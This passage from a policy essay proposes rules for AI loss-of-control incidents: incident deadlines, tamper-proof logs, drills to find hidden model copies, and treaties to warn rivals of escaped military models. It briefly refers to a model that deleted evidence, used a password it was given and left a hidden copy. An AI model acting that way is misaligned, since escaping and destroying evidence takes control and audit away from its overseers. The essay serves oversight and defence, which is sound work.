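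If the Secretary of Defense opposed the whole order, the dispute would go to the president, who might well take the military's side, as Boris Yeltsin did in Russia. The law could at least require the president to decide in writing within two days and send the decision to the same committees that receive the order.

The timetable's 72 hours begin on day 0, when the laboratory first has reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so a manager can postpone the deadline by not looking. The model had also deleted part of the evidence. Logs should therefore go continuously to a computer that neither the laboratory nor the model can alter. The evaluator should be able to search them, which would be the closest substitute for testing the soil outside the fence.

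Practice would also help. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which players acted as a committee of the National Security Council and recommended a response to an AI crisis. A laboratory could run a much smaller drill every few months to see how long it takes to find and disconnect a hidden copy. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends building security into systems from the beginning, which in this case would have meant never giving a planning model access to the password.

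### What needs other countries

A country can adopt nearly all of these rules alone. Guarding model weights, keeping logs and employing an evaluator help it whatever its rivals do. Limits on what models can do require agreement with other countries, as does a reliable exchange of warnings when a model crosses a border.

Deeks thinks a broad treaty is unlikely. *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (Deeks 2023) called approaches based on nuclear arms control "deeply flawed", and *Year Ahead* (Deeks 2023) gave several reasons. The threat from AI seemed less tangible than that from nuclear weapons, the leading AI states did not think they were in similar positions, and they kept their tools secret. The first reason has probably weakened as models have become more capable, but the secrecy remains. Deeks expected small groups of like-minded states to develop AI according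 to their own values, and to use measures such as sanctions, espionage and prosecution against rivals that misused it.

Allies have some power over each other's safety rules. An ally can close its ports to American nuclear ships, and it could similarly refuse to connect a shared military network to a model that no independent evaluator had tested. If several allies accepted each other's evaluations, a laboratory would have a practical reason to seek one, since it would count in all of those countries. A powerful ally might still persuade the others to make an exception.

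Rivals could start by agreeing to warn each other of accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement could cover escaped military models, because a government that found a rival's model on its networks would probably take it for an attack. Deeks has warned that clashes between different countries' autonomous cyber tools could escalate into an armed conflict that no person had decided to start.

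A warning about an escaped model would have to identify it well enough for the other side to find it and shut it down, and a rival might learn from those details how the model works. Governments would therefore be tempted to stay silent about minor escapes. But a warning agreement does not require inspections, and a country could promise to send warnings without waiting for others to do the same.

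Limits on capability would require much more trust. A legislature could pass a limit that takes effect only when the president certifies that named rivals have accepted the same limit and that inspectors can check compliance. Nobody yet has a reliable way to check what a model on a rival's classified network can do.
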